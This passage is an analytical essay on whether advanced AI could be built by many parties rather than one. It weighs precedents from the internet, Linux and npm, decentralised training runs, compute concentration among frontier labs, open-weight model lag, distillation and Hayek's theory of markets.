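The state projects stand out most clearly because they had no customer. AI is very different, because customers have bought each generation of models, although investors are paying for part of the work in the hope of a much better product later. AI also has no equivalent of critical mass. A model trained with half the computing power is somewhat worse, but its developer can still sell it.

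Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but a small firm can build a service on top of one. Training is also harder to divide among organisations. One developer normally has to run the main training process as a single job, whereas thousands of firms can separately work out how to use the finished model in hospitals or law offices.

The chip industry is the closest precedent overall. Like AI, it had customers at every stage, a few leading firms at the most expensive step, and a huge number of other firms around them. If AI continues to develop this way, a handful of rivals will probably train the most capable models, and the wider market will add to what those models can do.

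Automated research could change this. Cornish mines and chipmakers benefited from improvements by using them to produce goods to sell. A developer that uses its best model to build the next one benefits before selling access to anyone, so it would have less reason to release each improvement and more reason to keep it secret. In those two ways, AI development would be more like the Manhattan Project than it is today.

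## What open-source software and the internet show about unplanned systems

Software resembles AI more closely than engines or bombs do, because people can copy it at almost no cost. It also provides the most popular examples of large systems that supposedly nobody designed, the internet and the Linux operating system. Both started from a design that a few people had worked out in advance, even though no authority decides who joins the internet and programmers from hundreds of competing companies work on Linux.

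### How the internet grew

The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the ARPANET, a network that carried its first message between two computers in California in October 1969. The engineers Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published a common set of rules in 1974 for connecting it with other kinds of network. These developed into TCP/IP, which specifies how computers split data into packets, address them and resend any that get lost. The Defense Department made every computer on the ARPANET switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983.

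Common rules save a lot of work. Suppose there are 50 kinds of network and 200 applications, such as email and video calls. If programmers have to adapt every application to every network, they need 50 × 200 = 10,000 adaptations. With one shared set of rules, each network and each application needs only one adaptation, for a total of 50 + 200 = 250. Common rules also let inventors add something new without network operators' permission, as Tim Berners-Lee did with the World Wide Web.

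Public money supported the internet's early growth too. The US National Science Foundation funded the main American backbone from the mid-1980s and kept most commercial traffic off it. It shut the backbone down in 1995, once private companies could carry the traffic. More than 70,000 separately run networks now exchange data under agreements they make with each other.

Nobody planned the internet's size, layout or uses, but Cerf and Kahn did set out to provide its central ability, which is to get data from any computer to any other across networks with different owners. The internet is therefore good evidence that many parties can build a system together, but weaker evidence that a very capable system can appear without anyone deciding to make it.

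Uncoordinated growth has also made the internet's core protocol hard to replace. The original version, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so engineers published a successor, IPv6, in the 1990s. By 2025 only about half of Google's users connected through IPv6, because a network that switches early gains little until others switch too. If AI agents settle on a protocol such as MCP or A2A, its early design choices could last just as long.

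### Linux and its paid volunteers

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version of Linux in 1991. Linux is a kernel, the part of an operating system that divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among programs. It now runs on all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers and, through Android, on most smartphones.

The Linux Foundation counted about 15,600 contributors to the Linux kernel from more than 1,400 companies between 2005 and 2017. In the last period the foundation's 2017 report covered, unpaid developers made about 8% of the changes, while Intel's staff alone made 13%. Companies that compete to sell chips, phones or servers all need a good kernel, and few of them make money from the kernel itself, so it makes sense for them to share the cost of developing it. Cornish mine owners shared their engine designs for much the same reason.

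Linux also has a hierarchy. A programmer sends a change to the maintainer of one part of the kernel, such as a file system. The maintainer passes good changes up towards Torvalds, who has the final say over the official version. Anyone who dislikes his decisions can copy the code and start a rival version, which limits his power, but few people want to maintain a whole kernel by themselves.

Torvalds also followed an existing model of what an operating system should do: Unix, which Bell Labs had developed from 1969. People ran his kernel with tools from Richard Stallman's GNU project, a deliberate effort to write a free version of Unix. Thousands of contributors could work without a detailed plan partly because they already agreed on what they were building.

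### What left-pad revealed

npm is a closer match for a market of AI services. It is a registry where JavaScript programmers publish packages, pieces of code that other people can reuse. There are well over two million of them, and nobody does for npm what Torvalds does for Linux. One package can depend on a second, which depends on a third, and so on. Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2019 that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Just 391 maintainers each had influence over more than 10,000 packages. Many people who do this kind of work are unpaid: in a 2024 survey of open-source maintainers by the company Tidelift, 60% said they received no money for it.

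In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu got into a dispute with the messaging company Kik, which wanted the name of his package "kik". npm, the company that ran the package registry, sided with Kik because, it said, users would expect that name to lead to the messaging app. Koçulu then withdrew kik and 272 other packages. One was left-pad, about eleven lines of code that add characters to the start of text until it reaches a given length.

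Within minutes, hundreds of software installations were failing every minute. Another programmer, Cameron Westland, published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but numbered it version 1.0.0. The errors continued because Babel, a widely used tool for making new JavaScript run in old browsers, relied on a package called line-numbers, which required exactly version 0.0.3 of left-pad. npm restored that version from a backup two and a half hours after the trouble began.

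Most of the people whose software broke had never chosen to use left-pad, and many had probably never heard of it. They knew which packages they had picked, but not what those packages relied on several steps down. Because the code was open, Westland could legally copy it to help with the repair, but only the company running the registry could restore the missing version.

npm also changed its rules on removing packages. *A single Node of failure* notes that many other registries already made removal impossible. btw.media reports that npm first limited removals without its approval to the 24 hours after publication, and the usual window is now 72 hours.

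A market of AI agents could have the same weakness. A firm that hires an agent may not know which other agents that agent hires, or whose model they all run on. If that model became unavailable, as Anthropic's best models did for twenty days in June 2026, many apparently independent services could fail together. This would be harder to fix than the left-pad failure, because outsiders can't republish a model whose parameters are secret.

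### Why open production works, and where it stops

The programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain Linux's success in a 1997 essay, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. Large software projects usually suffer because programmers have to coordinate. If n people all need to talk to each other, there are

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs of people, or 4,950 pairs for a team of a hundred. Raymond's answer was that people looking for bugs mostly don't need to talk to each other. If a hundred of them report to one maintainer, there are only a hundred lines of communication. A large crowd also uses a program in many different ways, so somebody will probably run into each bug, and somebody else may see at once how to fix it. He summed this up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

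People have to look at the code, though. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious bug in OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the web relied on. The faulty code had been public for two years, but the project had only one full-time developer. Raymond also conceded that a crowd is much better at testing and improving a program than at starting one. Somebody first has to write a version that works well enough for others to see what it could become.

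In *Coase's Penguin* (2002), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler described open-source production as a third way to organise work, alongside firms and markets. Managers assign tasks in a firm and prices guide people in a market, whereas contributors to open projects choose their own tasks. Benkler thought this worked well because people know their own skills and interests better than any manager does. He gave three conditions for it: people must be able to work on the parts separately, some parts must be small enough for someone with little time, and checking and combining the parts must take little effort. An encyclopedia easily meets these conditions, but a novel doesn't, because chapters written by many strangers would rarely fit together into a good book.

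Benkler's explanation depends on contributors already owning the equipment they need, which for most software is an ordinary computer. It also fits Linux less well now that companies assign most contributors their work. When people choose their own tasks, dull jobs tend to go undone, and the obvious solution is to pay someone to do them.

Benkler's conditions help explain why training a frontier model is much harder to divide among many people than adapting a finished one. Adapting a model can take one person a few hours on a rented computer, and the adapted model doesn't have to work with anyone else's.

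### Families of models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models and adapt each other's. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on the site. Developers can tag an adapted model with its "parent", and the researchers used these tags to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tuned, or trained further on new data. The other thirteen were quantised versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Some families were nearly 40 generations deep.

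The researchers found clear trends in how children differed from their parents:

- **Licences became looser.** Across about 320,000 parent-child pairs, 15% of the children had a different licence. The usual change was from a company's restrictive licence to a permissive one, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires developers to pass on its restrictions, but when a child's licence differed, it was most often one without them.
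- **Languages narrowed.** Large base models tended to list many languages, while their descendants listed only a few, most often English.
- **Documentation shrank.** A child's description was about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derived models had text that a program had generated automatically.
- **Tasks changed quite often.** The listed task differed in 23% of pairs, typically moving from general work with text towards narrower jobs such as classification.

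Laufer and colleagues also compared the tags that describe each model, using the same kind of similarity score that can match tasks to AI services. Two children of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, the children would resemble each other less, because each would differ from the parent in its own way. Developers seem to make the same changes independently. For example, if two developers adapt a model that lists ten languages and each keeps only English, their versions will resemble each other more than they resemble the original.

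This is a good example of order without a plan, but the order is mostly in how the models are labeled. A model whose developer lists only English may still write decent French. The automatic descriptions may make models look more alike than they are. The researchers could trace only the relationships that developers had recorded.

### Do the derivatives add ability?

The study can't show whether adapted models are more capable than their parents. Quantised versions usually aren't, since their purpose is to save memory while losing as little ability as possible. But fine-tuning can make a large difference. In early 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked answers. The training took less than half an hour on 16 graphics processors. They also made the model generate longer reasoning, and its score on a set of difficult maths problems rose from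 about 27% to 57%. However, Alibaba had paid for the original model, and the worked answers came from a Google model.

Merging, which combines the parameters of several models, supports the idea of a collective even more strongly. In 2024 Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a model good at Japanese with two good at maths. The merged model solved 52% of a set of Japanese maths problems, while the best of the three originals solved 30%. However, all three were fine-tuned versions of one model from the French company Mistral, and this kind of merging works because the models still have matching internal structures. Merges were also far rarer than other derivatives in the Hugging Face data.

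AI agents may soon do much of this adapting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports a test in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) in which agents got ten hours and one graphics processor to improve small base models. The best agent raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Versions from the companies that had trained the models scored 51.1%, so the companies were still much better at this than the agents in March 2026. Some of these gains probably came from teaching the models to use abilities they already had, since base models are often bad at following instructions.

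Derivatives extend what models can do, sometimes by a lot, but they start from models that a few companies paid to train. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones, so a community that builds only on open models starts with less capable ones.

### Training a model on scattered computers

That dependence would weaken if many small owners could train a large model together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* distinguishes this from one large company spreading a training run over several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of the second kind, with a dozen sites drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Such a run would help a single developer find enough electricity, but the developer would still control everything.

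The main obstacle for small owners is slow internet connections. In ordinary training, each computer uses its share of the data to work out how to change the model, and the computers exchange these changes after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, over a typical home connection, each exchange would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters. Training takes roughly 235,000 steps, so it would last about 5,000 years.

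Developers get around this by exchanging changes less often and sending much less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain how they did both for a model with 72 billion parameters. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps before sharing anything. It then sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, which is one in 64, and kept the rest to add to later updates. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, instead of the usual 32 bits. Together these savings reduce the data by a factor of

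64 × 32 / 14 ≈ 146

per exchange, or about 4,400 once the less frequent exchanges are included.

Strangers could join the run, so the organisers also needed to catch bad or lazy work. A program called a validator tested updates on a small amount of data to see whether they made the model better at predicting text. It marked participants down if their updates helped more on random data than on their assigned data, because that suggested they had copied somebody else. The best updates in each round, up to 20, went into the model, and participants earned rewards for their contributions.

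The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Hardware costs limited who could participate, since each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. At least 70 took part over the whole run, with about 17 contributing in an average round.

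A project by the company Pluralis came closer to using ordinary people's computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. The system split the model into seven stages, and each machine that did the training held only one, so no contributor had the whole model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The system did 63% as much training as a conventional data centre would have done with the same computing power.

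The table compares these runs using the common estimate that training takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who could join | Operations (in units of 10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 6 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 29 |
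| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | 48 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone with the hardware | 3 |

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest frontier models. Their computing power had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. A network as large as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could train a model on the scale of GPT-4. One with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin could reach the frontier of 2025. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could use 50 to 5,000 times more computing power than it does now, but won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

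It also estimates that growth could continue at the current rate for three to six years, which looks too high. At 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. The two 2026 runs in the table fall far short of that trend. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computing power as Psyche Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used less than either of the earlier runs.

Adding more computers also brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one group of machines to eight wasted as much as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continues, n groups lose a factor of

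1.5^(log n / log 8),

which is about 6 for 10,000 groups. A frontier developer would have no reason to accept such a loss when it can afford a data centre.

Even if this kind of training did catch up, it would support only one of the three claims about superintelligence without a single maker. Many parties would have supplied the computers, but the product would be one model with the ability in one place, and somebody would have planned it. For example, Covenant AI chose its model's design and data, and Pluralis operated the program that admitted machines to its training run.

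A contest in the summer of 2026, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, left more to the participants. Anyone could take the current best version of a model, train it further however they liked, and submit the result. A submission replaced the current best if it predicted the same passages of text better by more than chance could explain. This happened 203 times in 70 days, much as each new furnace in Cleveland improved slightly on the last. The winning model had only 8.6 billion parameters but averaged 62% on eleven benchmarks, against 58% for Covenant-72B. Nobody has documented what data the participants used, so part of that lead could come from training on benchmark questions. The organisers still fixed the model's architecture and decided what counted as an improvement.

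Developing a model in public doesn't require scattered computers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a project that shares its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. By the same formula, using the 23 billion parameters that are active at a time, training this model on 18 trillion tokens takes about five times as much computing power as training Covenant-72B. One foundation, set up by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife, donated all of the computing power.

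### What the successful cases share

The internet, Linux and npm consist of parts that people can change separately, and these parts fit together because everyone accepts the same interfaces. Copying is easy, so one person's improvement can reach everyone else. Before many others joined, a few people had usually planned a core, such as Cerf and Kahn's protocol, Torvalds's first kernel or a company's base model. npm's packages had no common design, but a company ran the registry and could overrule its users in an emergency.

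Like open-source software and the internet, a market of AI agents would have separate parts and, increasingly, common interfaces. Its most capable parts would be harder to copy than open-source software, because the companies with the best models rent out access and keep the parameters secret. By analogy with the internet, nobody would need to plan how large the market became or what people used it for, but a few companies would have deliberately built the models that supplied most of its intelligence.

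Open-source software and the internet are a weaker guide to how capable a market of AI agents could become. People write the packages on npm and decide what to send over the internet, so these systems combine human work without replacing it. The agents in such a market could themselves choose tasks, create new agents and hire each other.

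## How concentrated the making of frontier AI is

Very few companies train frontier models. In its review of 2025, Interconnects, a newsletter about open AI models, counted four substantive sellers of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters secret. Epoch AI tracks five frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

Many more companies count as frontier developers if the standard is lower. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 14 companies whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4 by September 2024, eighteen months after its release, though the leading companies had advanced further by then.

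### The price of staying at the frontier

By July 2026, the most expensive AI training run to date had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites cost growth of 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and projections of one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. A tenfold rise in a little over three years is about twofold a year, so the cost of single runs may be growing more slowly than before. The newest estimates are rough because developers now disclose so little.

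The final training run also accounts for only a small share of spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the runs that produced its released models. Most of the rest went on basic research, experiments and generating training data. Budgets have since become much larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although this includes the cost of serving customers.

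Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five developers was using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors.

| Developer | Best estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
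| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 16 million, or 12 million if companies take six months rather than three to install new chips. The five therefore had between 38% and 51% of the world total. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems for other jobs, such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

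A lot of computing power lies outside the frontier laboratories, but few companies own it. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had roughly a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from these companies and a few others.

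The laboratories' share is probably rising too. In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, the top two laboratories start with 20% of the world's computing power, grow a third faster than the total each year, and have about 80% within five years.

Building at this scale takes a lot of money up front. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year. By October the plans were higher. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put them at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These four companies' combined spending of up to $740 billion in one year would be nearly three times what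 the Apollo programme cost in today's money.

### Why the costs push companies out

Korinek and Vipra distinguish three kinds of cost. Training a general model is a very large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use is a smaller one, and answering each extra request costs little. If training costs F, serving one user costs v, and there are n users, the average cost per user is

F / n + v.

Suppose the fixed cost of training, F, is $1 billion and the cost of serving each user, v, is $50 a year. A company with 100 million users then spends $60 per user, while a rival with 10 million spends $150. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and edit letters, so a company can spread its training costs over many industries as well as many people.

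Price competition makes this worse for the smaller company. If two developers sell nearly identical models, each can win customers by undercutting the other, until the price approaches the $50 it costs to serve a user. At that price, neither earns back what it spent on training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point in 2024, when many observers believed prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

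The leader might gain a further advantage from its users, whose requests and corrections provide training data. Korinek and Vipra thought this effect was real but not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a follower can benefit more than the leader if the value of additional data falls quickly as a developer collects more. But the effect may be getting stronger. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training agents directly on user feedback, which a developer can't collect if people run its model on their own machines.

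### The case for a natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Korinek and Vipra argue that the rising cost of frontier models increasingly pushes the industry toward natural monopoly, because a market of a given size can support fewer developers as costs rise.

For example, suppose customers pay developers $40 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. The market then has room for four developers. If the cost triples every year while the market doubles, there will be room for two after one year and one after two years. If the market triples while the cost doubles, there will be room for six after one year. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether the market or the cost would grow faster.

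So far the market seems to have kept up. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, while its spending on computing power grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. The number of serious competitors has also held up better than one might have expected in 2023. The first version of Korinek and Vipra's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) described GPT-4 as having a significant lead. A year later, users comparing answers would have preferred OpenAI's top-ranked model to Meta's, in fifth place, only 57% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

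Some companies have also dropped out. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to its rival Anthropic, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

Some owners have reasons to stay in frontier AI besides selling access to models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give its Llama models away without harming its main business. Governments may also pay to have a developer of their own.

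A few companies are enough for fierce competition. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard economic model in which market power is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of equal competitors. Going from one company to four reduces it from 1 to 0.25, while going from ten to twenty-five reduces it only from 0.10 to 0.04. A handful of rivals can therefore give customers most of the benefits of competition. Price wars between AI companies are good evidence that no single project controls the market, but not that development is spread across many companies.

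### How far behind are the others?

The small number of companies at the frontier matters less if rivals and smaller developers can soon match them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days each open-weight model lagged behind the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of many tests.

The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, it was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gaps for earlier models at release show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025,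 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

Other measurements suggest a longer gap. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the period from January to May 2026, and its collection of studies on open-weight models puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have tuned some open models to the public questions.

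Kimi also did less well with real users than on benchmarks. The firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world when it launched in October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports that it came 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks agents by their performance in more than 17,500 of users' own work sessions. It was still the best open-weight model in that ranking.

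Few people can run such a model themselves. Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Most users therefore have to rent access from a company with a data centre. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

But the cost of any fixed level of ability falls very quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite yearly drops of fivefold to thirteenfold. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI cut the cost of generating text with GPT-4 by 92% in under 18 months, or more than fivefold a year, while also improving the model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

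*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that many users still pay several times the price of an open model. Switching is costly, and some businesses want a supplier they can hold responsible when something goes wrong.

### Copying by distillation

Followers stay close partly through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. A developer that trains a model to reason by trial and reward has to let it attempt each hard problem many times, and most of the computing power goes to failed attempts. A follower can skip those attempts by collecting the finished solutions and training its own model to imitate them step by step.

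DeepSeek measured the difference in its January 2025 paper on R1. The company trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba by trial and reward for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another copy on about 800,000 examples, written largely by R1. The copy trained by trial and reward solved 47% of the problems from a difficult maths competition, while the copy trained on the examples solved 73%.

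There is little good evidence on what distillation costs at the frontier. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects a scenario in which the price of matching the previous generation of frontier models falls from tens of millions of dollars to a few million. The scenario assumes that somebody keeps releasing good open-weight models to start from.

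Followers can also save money by copying ideas. About nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. A competitor that knew in advance which methods would succeed could have skipped much of that work, but real competitors have only part of that knowledge.

Distillation alone can't put a follower in front, because it requires a better model to copy. That model's developer can also make copying harder by banning accounts that collect answers in bulk or by hiding the model's reasoning.

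The main weakness of all these comparisons is that they leave out unreleased models. Raschka measures the delay from a closed model's public release, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had used a model as good as Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing Fable 5.1, Kimi's real delay in November would have been about five months instead of two. The models that refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October were internal, so the gap between internal and public models isn't only hypothetical. If developers hold back their best models for longer, the true delay could grow without changing the public figures.

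### Where better algorithms come from

Small developers can't match the leaders' spending, so their prospects depend heavily on better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues attribute most algorithmic progress to many small changes. That would help small developers, who could adopt the changes one at a time as others published them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reach a very different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most saved less than half the computing power. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced computing power by a factor of only 7.9, because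 some overlapped.

The researchers then tested whether some improvements matter more in larger models. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^(−α) with an old design and as C^(−β) with a new one, where C is computing power and β is greater than α. The new design can match the old one with f(C) times less computing power, where

f(C) = k · C^(1 − α/β)

and k is a constant. If α and β were equal, the saving would be the same at every size. If α/β is 0.7, a thousandfold increase in computing power makes the saving about eight times larger.

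They found this pattern when they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. To reach an easy target, the Transformer needed about 8 times less computing power, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times less. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352. A second change, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data, added a factor of 3.7. The total for everything they considered was 3,360, so on a logarithmic scale the two changes account for

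log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

of the progress.

This weakens Hanson's case that grand insights account for little of AI's progress, but the 88% is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the researchers extrapolated far beyond the models they trained to get the factor of 352. Small errors in α or β would change that factor a lot. They also didn't test better training data, and they stopped at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

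*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building larger models and trying to improve them. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that improve models of a fixed size instead.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used the test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of computing power, progress shared by the whole field, and each developer's own methods. Computing power explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The best model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the best at the start, while shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computing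 power. Thompson also worked on the study with Gundlach, so the two results aren't fully independent, though the methods are very different.

Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The computing power that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Microsoft's models performed as well as a typical small developer's would have with 60 times the computing power. Microsoft had trained some of its small models partly on text generated by larger models, so distillation may explain part of this advantage.

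If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small developers gain less than large companies from the same published idea, and they may also overlook the best ideas. In training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips. An improvement that helps greatly at a huge scale can look unimpressive in a small test. If an idea made small models slightly worse but very large ones much better, a small laboratory would probably abandon it after the first experiment.

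*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about the long run. It argues that small models eventually approach the frontier, even if some progress favours large ones, as long as some progress reaches everyone. But it concedes that secret methods could slow this down substantially. Eventual catch-up would also matter little if superintelligence arrived before small developers caught up.

The findings also imply a limit on what a single project could achieve through automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that if new algorithms need large amounts of computing power, a sudden leap in algorithms won't produce an equal leap in ability until the developer has enough chips. This would slow an intelligence explosion but favour companies that already have the chips.

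### Which links are diffuse?

Development is diffuse at one end of the supply chain and very concentrated at the other.

| Link | Who does it | Is it diffuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the most advanced chips | About three companies | No |
| Designing AI chips | Mostly Nvidia, with Google and Amazon designing their own | No |
| Owning data centres | Five American companies own 71% of computing power | No |
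| Training frontier models | Four or five companies | No |
| Training open-weight models | A more crowded field, with Chinese companies in the lead | In part |
| Adapting models | Anyone who can rent a suitable computer | Yes |
| Building services and agents | Many thousands of firms and individuals | Yes |

The links are even less independent than this suggests. Google designs chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, trains its own frontier models, invests in Anthropic, and rents computers to it. Anthropic and Google compete to sell models, but Google's decisions about who gets its chips could affect both of them.

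Training on scattered home computers is still too small in scale to change the upper part of the table. Firms in the lower part rely on the companies above them to sell access to their models or publish them. Once a developer releases a frontier model, thousands of firms can build on it within hours, but the developer can also keep it for itself.

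## How a market can solve problems no participant could solve

If thousands of firms build their agents on the same few models, anything a market achieves beyond what those models can do alone has to come from how the agents deal with each other. The classic reason to expect such gains comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices let people act on far more knowledge than any one of them has. Computer scientists have since built small artificial economies in which programs trade, and some of these solve problems that none of their members could solve alone.

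### What a price can carry

Much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment. A shipper might know, for example, which steamers are about to sail half empty. Hayek thought a central planner would rarely learn such things, because the statistics that reach a planner lump them together. He was responding to the economist Oskar Lange, who had defended a form of market socialism.

Prices pass on the part of this knowledge that other people need. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises either way, and manufacturers use less tin without having to know why. Some switch to other metals, whose prices then rise too, so the people who use those metals also adjust.

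Nobody in this example could have worked out the best use of the world's tin, yet the market moves towards it. Hayek conceded that the adjustment is probably never perfect. The answer is also narrow, because a manufacturer can learn from the price that tin is scarce, but somebody still has to work out how to make a can without it.

AI might weaken Hayek's objection to planning. A single system that could talk to every employee, as Genewein and colleagues imagine, could take in far more local detail than Lange's planners, but it would still learn only what people were willing to tell it.

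### Running a computer as a market

Three decades before Drexler published his theory of AI services, he and Miller proposed in *Markets and Computation* (1988) that programs should buy and sell processor time, storage and each other's services. The owner of a machine charges a program for running on it. That program passes the cost on to whichever program it serves, possibly with a fee, and the person at the end of the chain pays the total. Programs then have a reason to give up a resource when another program has a better use for it.

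Miller and Drexler thought such a market could become intelligent. They judged intelligence by the range of goals a system can achieve and by how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. By this standard, a market can be intelligent without having goals of its own, and they argued that human society is the most intelligent system known. Like Weyl's claim, their argument implies that markets are intelligent long before any AI joins them.

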